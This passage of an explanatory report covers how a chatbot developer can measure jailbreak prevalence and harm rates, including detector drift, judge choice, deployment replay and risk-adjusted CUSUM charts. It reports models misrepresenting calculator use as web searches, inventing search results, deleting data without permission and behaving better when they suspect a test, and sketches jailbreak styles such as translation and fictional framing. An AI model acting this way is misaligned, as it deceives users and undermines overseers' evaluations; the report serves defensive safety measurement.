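Human reviewers can apply a written definition with more judgement than a classifier, but they can only review a small sample. If the attack share is 1%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts will contain about 100 attacks, give or take 20, so a rise to 1.2% would be hard to detect. Reviewers should see the user's message without the model's reply. This is easy for the first message in a conversation, but later messages often make no sense without the earlier replies.

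Even careful reviewers need a precise definition of an attack. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts that another dataset had labelled as jailbreaks and kept only about 900. Many of the others were role-play stories designed to get one particular kind of explicit content, which didn't fit the study's definition of a reusable jailbreak. A developer might reasonably count these stories as attacks, which would more than double the number of attacks.

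Reviewing only the prompts that a classifier has flagged saves time, but it can't measure the attack share. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* when they searched public conversations for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claims to be conscious. They checked flagged replies by hand, which showed how often the flags were right but not how many cases the detectors had missed or how common the behaviour was.

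A better method is to review some unflagged prompts too, but fewer of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest does this for posts that break its rules. A risk score makes suspicious posts more likely to enter the sample, and the calculation then gives them less weight, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. With the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The risk score only affects which posts enter the sample. A language model labels them using the written policy, and people check some of its labels.

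The paper also gives a formula for correcting labelling errors. If p is the true share, r the fraction of real cases that the labeller catches and f the fraction of innocent cases it wrongly flags, then

measured share = r·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

For example, suppose a prompt classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. If the true attack share were 1%, the measured share would be 1.9%, and more than half of the flagged prompts would be ordinary. If the true share tripled to 3%, the measured share would not quite double, to 3.7%. The formula recovers the true shares only if the analyst knows r and f for the current traffic, and r falls when attackers find wordings the classifier misses.

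Account investigations can find attacks whose individual prompts look innocent, such as a malware project split into small programming tasks. But like campaign labels, they may mostly find attackers who succeeded. A developer could keep the model's answers from affecting the attack share by investigating a random sample of accounts with the replies hidden, although this would be slow and would catch few attackers. Stolen accounts would still be hard to spot.

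### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Attackers change their methods, so a detector that works well at first may gradually miss more attacks. Piet and colleagues studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, favouring either those with the most votes, to represent novices who copy something popular, or those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users who follow trends. They added about 900 jailbreaks from online forums and prompt collections, and inserted harmful requests into those that lacked one. The ordinary prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. To remove hidden jailbreaks, the researchers ran the WildChat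 prompts through another model, Mistral, read the 1,200 that drew replies flagged as toxic, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that Mistral refused would have stayed among the ordinary prompts, so the labels still depended partly on a model's answers.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on its own labels. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of ordinary prompts, this cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as with retraining on human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of the next week's attacks.

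The retrained detector worked much less well on attacks unlike anything in its training data. The researchers tested two kinds of automatically generated attack, which got harmful replies 77% and 74% of the time. The detector caught only 9% and 12% of them. Retraining a detector on its own labels can't teach it to catch attacks that it labels as ordinary prompts.

The researchers fixed the number of jailbreaks drawn per day, so the study doesn't measure how the attack share changes. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and they left out attacks spread over several messages. Real detectors may therefore go out of date faster than this one.

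Later work looks for new attack methods in groups of prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the last ten attack prompts with each known method, and raises an alarm if even the closest match fits poorly three times in a row. This detected 45.8% of new sources of attack, and a version that used the whole history of prompts detected 64.8%. The method doesn't require data on whether the attacks succeeded, but it uses the target model's activations, which may reflect whether the model is about to refuse. It also assumes that the prompts are already known to be attacks and come from one source at a time, which is generally not true of real traffic.

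### What missed attacks do to the rate on ordinary prompts

Missing 5.5% of attacks would lower the measured attack share only from 1% to 0.945%. It can change the measured harm rate for ordinary traffic much more, because the missed attacks are counted as ordinary traffic.

Suppose a million prompts include 10,000 attacks, and the other 990,000 prompts produce 99 harmful outputs. The detector misses 550 of the attacks.

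| | No missed attacks | 550 missed, 2% succeed | 550 missed, 40% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts counted as ordinary | 990,000 | 990,550 | 990,550 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 99 | 110 | 319 |
| Apparent harm rate per 100,000 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 32.2 |

If the missed attacks succeed as often as known ones, the apparent harm rate on ordinary prompts rises by about 11%. If they are a new type that succeeds 40% of the time, the rate more than triples. The 11% figure is probably too low even for familiar attacks, because the ones Karne's classifiers missed were more likely to succeed.

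The jump to 32.2 is wrong as a measure of harm to ordinary users, but it is a useful warning that something in the traffic classed as ordinary is producing far more harm than before. If the developer grades every reply, it has only 319 harmful conversations to read to find the cause, and about two-thirds of them would involve the new attack. A jump like this could instead come from a real fault in how the model handles innocent requests, which the developer would also want to know about.

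This warning depends on labeling prompts as attacks without using the model's replies. If every prompt that got a harmful reply counted as an attack, the 220 successful new attacks would move into the attack figures and the harm rate on ordinary prompts would not jump. The developer also has to grade replies to unflagged prompts. If it checks only flagged conversations for harm, it will miss both the new attacks and the harmful replies to them.

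### Counting prompts, conversations or accounts

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts in 20,000 conversations from 5,000 accounts. A hundred people send one attack each, and one person runs a script that sends 900, each in a new conversation. The attack share depends heavily on whether the service counts prompts, conversations or accounts, and so does the amount it falls when the script stops.

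| Unit | Attack share with the script | Attack share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Conversations | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Accounts | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Adjusting a per-prompt harm rate still requires the share of prompts that are attacks, but the share of accounts that send attacks is a better guide to how many people are attacking. It is also less sensitive to the model's robustness, because people who retry after a refusal add prompts without adding accounts. However, it can overstate the number of attackers, because one person can open thousands of accounts.

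WildChat labels a conversation toxic if a classifier flags any message in it, so long conversations are more likely to get the label by mistake. If each message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a conversation with 50 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one.

A few very active users can dominate real data. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34% of English conversations in WildChat involved writing fiction, but 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. When they counted one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. They estimated who the users were by grouping 12,947 IP addresses into about 10,000 people, based on location and similar prompts. Harmful activity can be similarly concentrated. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that ten accounts posted 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious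 content on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Neither study measured attacks on a model, but both suggest checking whether a change in the attack share comes from a few accounts. An analyst can do this by recalculating the share without the ten most active attackers. The analyst also has to be careful with margins of error, because 900 prompts from one script provide much less information about attackers in general than 900 prompts from different people.

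### Measuring the success rate consistently

The measured attack success rate can also change with the judge, even if the model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three models with three judges. Averaged over attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 20.0% when a specially trained classifier judged the replies, and 26.8% when a general language model did. A developer that switched from the trained classifier to the language model might think its model had become a third more vulnerable.

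Multiplying old results by a constant would not fix this. For an attack that translates the request into less common languages, the success rate was 62.7% according to the trained classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. For one that hides the request in a fictional scene, the rates were 0% and 37.3%. Switching between the two would therefore change the overall rate by an amount that depends on which attacks were common that month.

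Searching for refusal phrases seems especially unreliable. In many of the translation attacks, the model just translated the request back into English. That reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker. Mishra and colleagues report an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that a phrase search had counted as answers. Only 13 of those replies gave harmful help.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, the language-model judge found that Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 unmodified harmful requests. When they repeated each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On one model, an attack that rewords the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than the fictional scene, but 50 points lower when the researchers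 limited both to five candidate replies.

The safest way to measure a harm rate per prompt is to judge the one reply each prompt received. The same judge should grade flagged and unflagged traffic, because otherwise a prompt's chance of counting as harmful would depend on whether the detector had labelled it an attack.

### Relabelling old traffic after an update

Improving an attack detector can make two periods look different even if nothing else has changed. Suppose a model receives a million prompts in each of two months. Each month, 10,000 of the prompts are attacks, 2% of which succeed, and the ordinary prompts produce 99 harmful outputs. The old detector misses 20% of attacks, and the new one misses 1%. If the developer switches detectors between the months, the measured attack share rises from 0.80% to 0.99%, while the apparent harm rate on ordinary prompts falls from 14.0 to 10.2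 per 100,000. Attacks appear to have increased by almost a quarter, and the model appears to have become much safer for ordinary users.

The solution is to run the new detector on both months before comparing them. Pinterest does something similar when its policies change. Dobi and colleagues record which version produced each label, and periodically relabel old samples so the figures stay comparable. An AI developer could do the same by storing a random sample of prompts and replies from each month, as far as its privacy rules allow. It would need to regrade the replies whenever it changed the judge.

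Weekly retraining makes this more important, because each week's attack share then comes from a different detector. The developer should block attacks with the latest version as soon as it is ready, but should use a single version to compare March with September.

Even then, the detector may miss more attacks in the later month because it has had less time to learn the newest methods. The latest attack share is therefore provisional and will often rise when a later detector rechecks the same prompts.

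## Separating more attacks from weaker robustness

If a developer has measured the attack share and the attack success rate the same way in two periods, it can use a standard formula from demography to calculate how much each contributed to a change in the harm rate. The formula always gives an answer, but it only divides the change arithmetically between the two. To find out whether a weaker model attracted the extra attacks, the developer needs some kind of experiment.

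### Dividing up one rise

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot's model at the start of May. In April, 1% of prompts are attacks and 2% of the attacks succeed. In May, both figures are 3%. The harm rate on ordinary prompts is 0.01% in both months.

| Per 100,000 prompts | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful outputs from them | 20 | 90 |
| Ordinary prompts | 99,000 | 97,000 |
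| Harmful outputs from them | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| All harmful outputs | 29.9 | 99.7 |

The harm rate rises by 69.8 per 100,000. In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a difference like this into a part due to the mix and a part due to the rates within each group. With p for the attack share, a for the attack success rate and b for the harm rate on ordinary prompts, the Kitagawa decomposition is

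Δh = Δp × (ā − b̄) + Δa × p̄ + Δb × (1 − p̄),

where Δ means the change from April to May and a bar means the average of the two months.

The attack share rose by 2 percentage points, and attacks were on average 2.49 points more likely than ordinary prompts to cause harm. The larger share therefore contributes 2% × 2.49%, or 49.8 per 100,000. The attack success rate rose by 1 point and the average attack share was 2%, so the higher success rate contributes 1% × 2%, or 20.0 per 100,000. The harm rate on ordinary prompts didn't change, so it contributes nothing. The contributions add up to exactly 69.8 per 100,000.

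The analyst uses the same method for more than two kinds of traffic. For each kind, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the average harm rate, and the change in harm rate by the average share, then adds up the results.

The averages are needed because the share of adversarial prompts and their success rate both changed. The harm rate would have risen by 39.8 if only the share had changed, and by 10.0 if only the success rate had changed. The remaining 20.0 of the increase arises because the 2,000 extra attacks also succeeded at the higher rate. Kitagawa's formula splits this overlap equally between the share and the success rate. The equal split is a convention, and other common methods assign the whole overlap to one of the two.

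| Method | Due to attack share | Due to attack success |
|---|---|---|
| April's success rate on May's traffic | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| May's success rate on April's traffic | 59.8 | 10.0 |
| Kitagawa | 49.8 | 20.0 |

Risk adjustment applies April's success rate to May's traffic, which gives an expected 69.7 harmful outputs per 100,000. The observed figure was 99.7, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.43, while the crude ratio of May to April is 3.3. The same data support both the statement that harm was 43% above expectation and the statement that the change in success rate explains 20.0 of the 69.8 increase per 100,000.

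### Three explanations for the same numbers

None of these figures necessarily measures the harm that the update caused. To estimate that, we need to know how much harm would have occurred in May without the update.

If the extra attackers came because of an election, they would have come without the update too, and the old model would have had a harm rate of 69.7. The update therefore caused 30.0 of the rise. If they came because they heard that the new model was easier to beat, the attack share would have stayed at 1% without the update, and the harm rate at 29.9. In that case, the loss of robustness caused the whole rise of 69.8, including the 49.8 that Kitagawa's formula assigns to the attack share. If the weakness drew half of the extra attackers, the update caused 49.9 of the rise.

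Kitagawa's 20.0 is lower than any of these. The true effect could be that low if the old model would have refused more attackers and so led to more retries, but we can't tell from the decomposition whether it would have.

The model may also not have gotten weaker at all. Suppose crude attacks succeed 1% of the time and sophisticated ones 6% of the time, in both months. If sophisticated attacks made up 20% of all attacks in April and 40% in May, the overall success rate would rise from 2% to 3% with no change in the model. An analyst who could tell the two kinds of attack apart would apply the same formula to three kinds of traffic and attribute all 69.8 to the mix.

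Several experiments can help separate these explanations. The table shows the result each would give in this example if it worked perfectly. Harm rates are per 100,000 prompts.

| Experiment | Weaker model, attackers came anyway | Weaker model drew the attackers | Same robustness, better attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April's attacks on the new model | 3% succeed | 3% succeed | 2% succeed |
| May's users split at random between models | Old 69.7, new 99.7 | Old 29.9, new 99.7 | Both 99.7 |
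| May's prompts on the old model | Harm rate 69.7 | Harm rate 69.7 | Harm rate 99.7 |
| April's conversations replayed through the new model | Harm rate 39.9 | Harm rate 39.9 | Harm rate 29.9 |

Any of the four can distinguish a weaker model from better attackers. Only random assignment can show whether the weakness attracted the attackers, and only if attackers react solely to the model they were given.

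### A constant set of attacks

The easiest option is to save a set of attacks and run it on every new version of the model. If the attacks and the grader both stay the same, a change in the success rate must come from the model or from chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a test of this kind with a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models, AI systems told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused more of these attacks than its predecessors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that this is expected, since the prompts were designed to beat the earlier models.

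That design can produce a gap between equally robust models. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 2% of all possible attacks, but on different ones. If a tester collects the attacks that beat the older model, the older model will fail on all of them and the newer model on almost none.

A model may also have seen the test attacks in training, so OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This helps check whether the training generalises, but it doesn't remove the bias from aiming the attacks at older models. The same bias may affect other comparisons. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, for instance, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A gap that wide probably reflects some real improvement, but its size depends on which models the jailbreaks were written to beat.

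A constant set also becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Astra scores 99.99% on another test, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Real attackers also move on to methods the set doesn't contain, so a model can keep a perfect score while resisting a smaller share of current attacks.

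A developer can slow this down by saving a random sample of attacks every month, whether or not they worked, and testing each new model version on every batch. If the new version does worse only on the latest batch, it may have a weakness that older attacks didn't exploit, or attackers may have tuned their prompts against it.

Another option is to hold the attacker constant instead of the prompts. In a separate test in the system card, automated attackers converse with each model and change their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI gives them a limited number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists every one. Each model faces attacks fitted to its own weaknesses, which is fairer to the older models. But the tester chooses the limit, and the result doesn't show how many real people would try that hard. OpenAI also ran its jailbreak tests without the filters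 that protect the live product, so they measure only the model.

### Random assignment of users

A developer could instead keep the old version running for a while and randomly assign half of accounts to it and half to the new version. Elections, new hacking tools and press coverage would then affect both groups alike, so a difference in harm too large to be chance must come from the version. That difference would include harm from any extra attacks people sent because they found their version easy to beat.

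For this to work, the developer has to randomly assign accounts to versions, rather than individual prompts. If it assigned each prompt separately, an attacker refused by one version might get the other on the next try. Both versions would then face much the same attacks, so the developer could compare how often attacks succeed but couldn't tell whether one version attracts more of them. The developer should also count harmful outputs per assigned account rather than per prompt, because the version can change how many prompts people send.

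Copying between the halves can make the result misleading. Suppose the new version's weakness drew all the extra attackers in May, but people in both halves copied the attackers' prompts. The attack share would be 3% in both halves, and the old version would have a harm rate of 69.7 instead of 29.9. The developer would wrongly conclude that the attackers would have come anyway. Assigning whole countries or languages to one version or the other would reduce copying between groups, but the developer would have far fewer units to compare, and they would differ in many other ways.

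The experiment also needs a lot of data. At an attack share of 1%, a rise in attack success from 2% to 3% increases the harm rate from 29.9 to 39.9 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would have to grade about 550,000 replies from each version. Grading only the replies to detected attacks would reduce that to about 3,800 per version, but this would leave out any attacks its detector missed. Both figures assume that prompts are independent, and the developer would need many more replies if a few scripts sent most of the attacks.

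Even a large experiment provides little evidence about attackers' slow reactions. Attackers may take months to learn that one model is easier to attack than another, and a developer that suspects its new version is weaker won't want to keep serving it that long to find out.

### An older model on today's prompts

To avoid exposing users to two versions, a developer can keep an old model unchanged and privately run a sample of each month's prompts through it. Any change in that model's harm rate must then come from the prompts.

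Running the old model on May's prompts measures expected harm without labelling any attacks. If its harm rate is 69.7 and the new model's is 99.7, the ratio is again 1.43. The old model's answers also reflect changes within a kind of traffic, such as a shift from crude to sophisticated attacks, that an analyst with only two labels would miss.

The weakness of this method is that attackers have tuned current prompts against the new model. Suppose again that the two models are equally robust, each failing on a different 2% of newly written attacks. If one in every hundred attack prompts in May is a copy of one that already worked on the new model, attacks succeed on that model about 3% of the time (0.99 × 2% + 1%). Those copies mostly fail on the old model, so its rate stays at about 2%. Although the copies are only 1% of the attacks, they make the new model look about 50% more vulnerable than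 the old one.

This bias favours the old model, while a test set built from attacks on older models favours the new one. So a new model that does worse even on attacks written to beat its predecessor has almost certainly lost some robustness, and one that does better even on attacks people have tuned against it is probably more robust.

The developer can reduce the bias by using only first messages from the days just after a release. It also has to decide whether to run the old model with today's filters or with the ones in place when it was current. Using today's filters isolates the change in the model, while using the original ones shows the change in the whole system.

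### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Replay does the reverse by having a new model answer old prompts. OpenAI has tested it on real traffic at a large scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the method in June as Deployment Simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe it in detail.

OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest. The model it plans to release then writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product, and another model grades the reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will reply badly after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI grades real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

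The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

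The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance so that it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. It filed the first set on 6 March, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

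Across the deployments, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical miss would be a forecast of 15 or 6.7. For forbidden content whose actual rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test did so in 7 of 13.

Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. Williams and colleagues note that it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is somewhat reassuring, since large changes matter most to a developer. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to be inaccurate for those that do.

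The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Changed prompts or a bad simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people sent the new model different prompts, or because the simulation didn't reproduce how the model behaves in the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors for GPT-5.4 by running it on two sets of conversations.

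| Comparison | What differs | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, against its real rate | Simulated or live conditions | Error in the simulation |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | Prompts | Error from changed prompts |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, against its real rate | Both | Full error of the forecast |

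The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so a good forecast doesn't prove that either is small. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation was off mainly because they generated replies through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed.

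This separation is close to what an analyst needs to explain a rise in harm. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4 gave a rate of 25.1. Taken at face value, the change of model accounts for 7.3 of the 21.2 extra cases per 100,000, and the other 13.9 come from changed prompts or errors in the simulation. The rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9, and replay also forecast 15.9. That suggests the new model's behaviour explains the fall, unless two errors happened to cancel.

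A developer could also run both models on both sets of conversations in the same simulator. In the April and May example, the harm rates would be 29.9 for the old model and 39.9 for the new model on April's prompts, and 69.7 for the old model and 99.7 for the new model on May's. The developer could use these four rates to calculate every row of the earlier table of methods without attack labels, but couldn't tell from them why May's prompts were different.

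A comparison between two models can also be more reliable than either forecast alone, because simulator faults that affect both equally cancel out. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks through both models, with another AI model imitating the software tools they called. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra.

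However, some faults don't cancel, such as a difference in how often the models suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may have behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes the improvement more credible, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. These employees also weren't attacking the models, so the result measures the models' own misbehaviour, not their robustness.

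Ordinary chat seems less affected by models recognising tests. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell real conversations from tests, it classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, but recognised nearly all conventional tests. This is an advantage of replay over a fixed set of attacks, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users.

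### The rarest harms

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If attacks are 1% of traffic, an attack success rate of 0.05% produces harm at that rate. For a very robust model, or for a rare request such as help with a biological weapon, replay may therefore find no harmful replies, and a doubling of the attack success rate could go unnoticed.

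More data helps only slowly. Williams and colleagues note that replaying one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as Pinterest does with posts. OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests for the rarest harms.

The sample also leaves out traffic where attackers may be common. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the models. It also excludes users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. A careful attacker would presumably withhold that permission, so the attack share in the sample could be well below the true share.

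### Why replay can't show how attackers will respond

In a replay, attackers never see the new model's answers, so they don't try again when a prompt fails, and they don't repeatedly resend a working prompt or share it with others. They also don't arrive or leave because of how robust the new model is.

In the example, replaying April's conversations would forecast a harm rate of 39.9 for May. The actual rate was 99.7, or 2.5 times the forecast, which is about as large as the worst error that changed prompts caused for GPT-5.4. A tripling of the attack share could therefore produce an error no bigger than those OpenAI has already seen, and OpenAI couldn't tell from the error's size whether the new model had attracted the attackers. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5.4 also covered only the period from one to three weeks after release, so they wouldn't include any slower reaction.

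In its announcement, OpenAI says a major concern is that releasing any model changes what people send, especially if they adapt to the model's new capabilities. Williams and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

Conversations with several messages are also harder to replay, because the saved text includes the old model's replies. Suppose the old model gave an attacker some of what they wanted, and the attacker then asked for the rest. The replay starts the new model at the second request, even though it might have refused the first. If the old model instead refused and the attacker gave up, the saved conversation ends before the messages that might have gotten past the new model.

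A developer could have another AI model play the user and continue the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This may be because ordinary users far outnumber attackers, so simulating attackers very poorly would hardly affect most rates. To forecast an attack, the simulated user would need to be about as persistent and inventive as real attackers, and a developer can learn how real attackers behave only by watching them.

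Williams and colleagues suggest that using the newest conversations may reduce the error from changed prompts, because traffic drifts over time. It would also include the latest attack methods. But people have tuned those attacks most closely to the old model, so the new model may look more robust than it will be once attackers target it.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested this approach by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would have the lower rate of some behaviour were right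 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, and it may be enough to tell rare problems from common ones. It is less useful for judging whether a model has become somewhat weaker. In the example, the update raises the harm rate on unchanged traffic from 29.9 to 39.9, a factor of 1.3, much smaller than the typical error.

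Individual forecasts can also be far off. Sheahan and Carroll, who extended the test to five OpenAI models, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for behaviours related to tool use and long tasks, which people rarely asked of chatbots in 2023. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

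Companies also usually hide a model's full reasoning, so auditors can't use it to help judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their analysis without showing the reasoning to the grader. The average error for behaviours that involve dishonesty rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can run the same prompts on any company's model. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of them to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag replies it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for more serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers were unsure why. Replies to WildChat prompts may reflect a general tendency that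 also predicts serious failures, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary mistakes. They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

WildChat is a constant set of prompts that today's models can't have influenced, so a difference between two models on it can't come from one of them attracting more attacks. But its jailbreaks date from 2023 and 2024, and its users had agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations, which probably discouraged some people with something to hide. Auditors still depend on the developer for data on how many attacks a model receives now and how often they succeed.

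## Choosing which rates to chart, report and act on

Replays and randomised trials can explain a rise in harm after someone has noticed it. To notice it, a developer needs continuously updated charts and a rule for when to act on them. Hospitals have a chart that adjusts for case mix one patient at a time, and it would work for prompts too. But it isn't safe to rely on that chart alone, because a change in the attacks can trigger false alarms or hide a real decline.

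### A chart that adjusts for each case

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones. Factories used it first. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it for surgeons whose patients differ in risk.

Let p be the expected risk of harm in one case, judged beforehand. Let R be the change in the odds of harm that the chart should detect, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The case's score W is

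W = ln[R / (1 − p + R·p)] if harm occurs,

W = ln[1 / (1 − p + R·p)] if it doesn't.

This is the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome would be if the odds had changed by a factor of R than if they had stayed the same. The chart adds each score to its running total X but never lets the total fall below zero:

new X = max(0, old X + W).

The chart signals when X reaches a chosen control limit. If R is 2, the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, and the scores for a prompt are as follows.

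| Expected risk | Score for a harmful reply | Score for a harmless reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (ordinary prompt) | +0.693 | −0.0001 |
| 2% (typical attack) | +0.673 | −0.020 |
| 50% (very dangerous attack) | +0.288 | −0.405 |

A harmful reply to an ordinary prompt counts for more than a harmful reply to an adversarial one. It takes about 6,900 harmless replies to ordinary prompts to offset one harmful reply, but only 34 failed attacks to offset one successful attack when each attack has a 2% expected chance of success.

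Steiner and colleagues tested the chart on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998. Without adjustment, it signalled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had been getting the easy cases.

They set the control limit at 4.5, which they calculated would give a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years at that hospital. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 operations on average. A chart of observed minus expected deaths, set to give equally few false alarms, would signal after an average of 485 operations. Many hospitals plot this difference because it is easy to read. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, advise those hospitals to run a CUSUM in the background to generate the alarms.

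A large chatbot would need a higher limit, because at 10,000 attacks a day a limit of 4.5 would produce a false alarm every couple of days. Raising the limit by 4.6, to 9.1, would make false alarms about 100 times rarer and delay detection of a doubling in attack success by only about 600 attacks. The chart could then detect a rise from 2% to 4% in about three hours if the developer graded every reply. These figures assume that attacks are independent. A script that sends one working prompt 500 times would break that assumption and could set off an alarm by itself.

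### How failed attacks can hide a loss of robustness

Suppose the developer charts only attacks and gives each one an expected risk of 2%. An update then doubles the success rate of the usual attacks to 4%, just as someone starts sending crude attacks that never work.

| Attacks received | Harmful outputs | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 usual attacks, 2% succeed | 20 | −5.9 |
| 1,000 usual attacks, 4% succeed | 40 | +7.9 |
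| The same, plus 1,000 crude attacks that fail | 40 | −11.9 |
| The same, with crude attacks scored at 0.1% expected risk | 40 | +6.9 |

The loss of robustness alone would push the charted value above 4.5, but the crude attacks more than offset it, and just 400 of them would have been enough. A plain attack success rate has the same problem, since 40 successes in 2,000 attacks is still 2%.

The last row shows the remedy of giving crude attacks a lower expected risk. To do this, the developer must be able to recognise them in advance from the prompts and have a record of how often they succeed. Crude attacks can hide the loss of robustness only if they arrive at the same time. If they stop before the update, they don't hide it, because the chart can't go below zero and so earlier failed attacks can't offset later harms.

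Retries distort the chart in a similar way. An attacker who fails 49 times and then succeeds lowers the score by about 0.3 overall, even though the attack worked. This is another reason to count each attacker once where possible.

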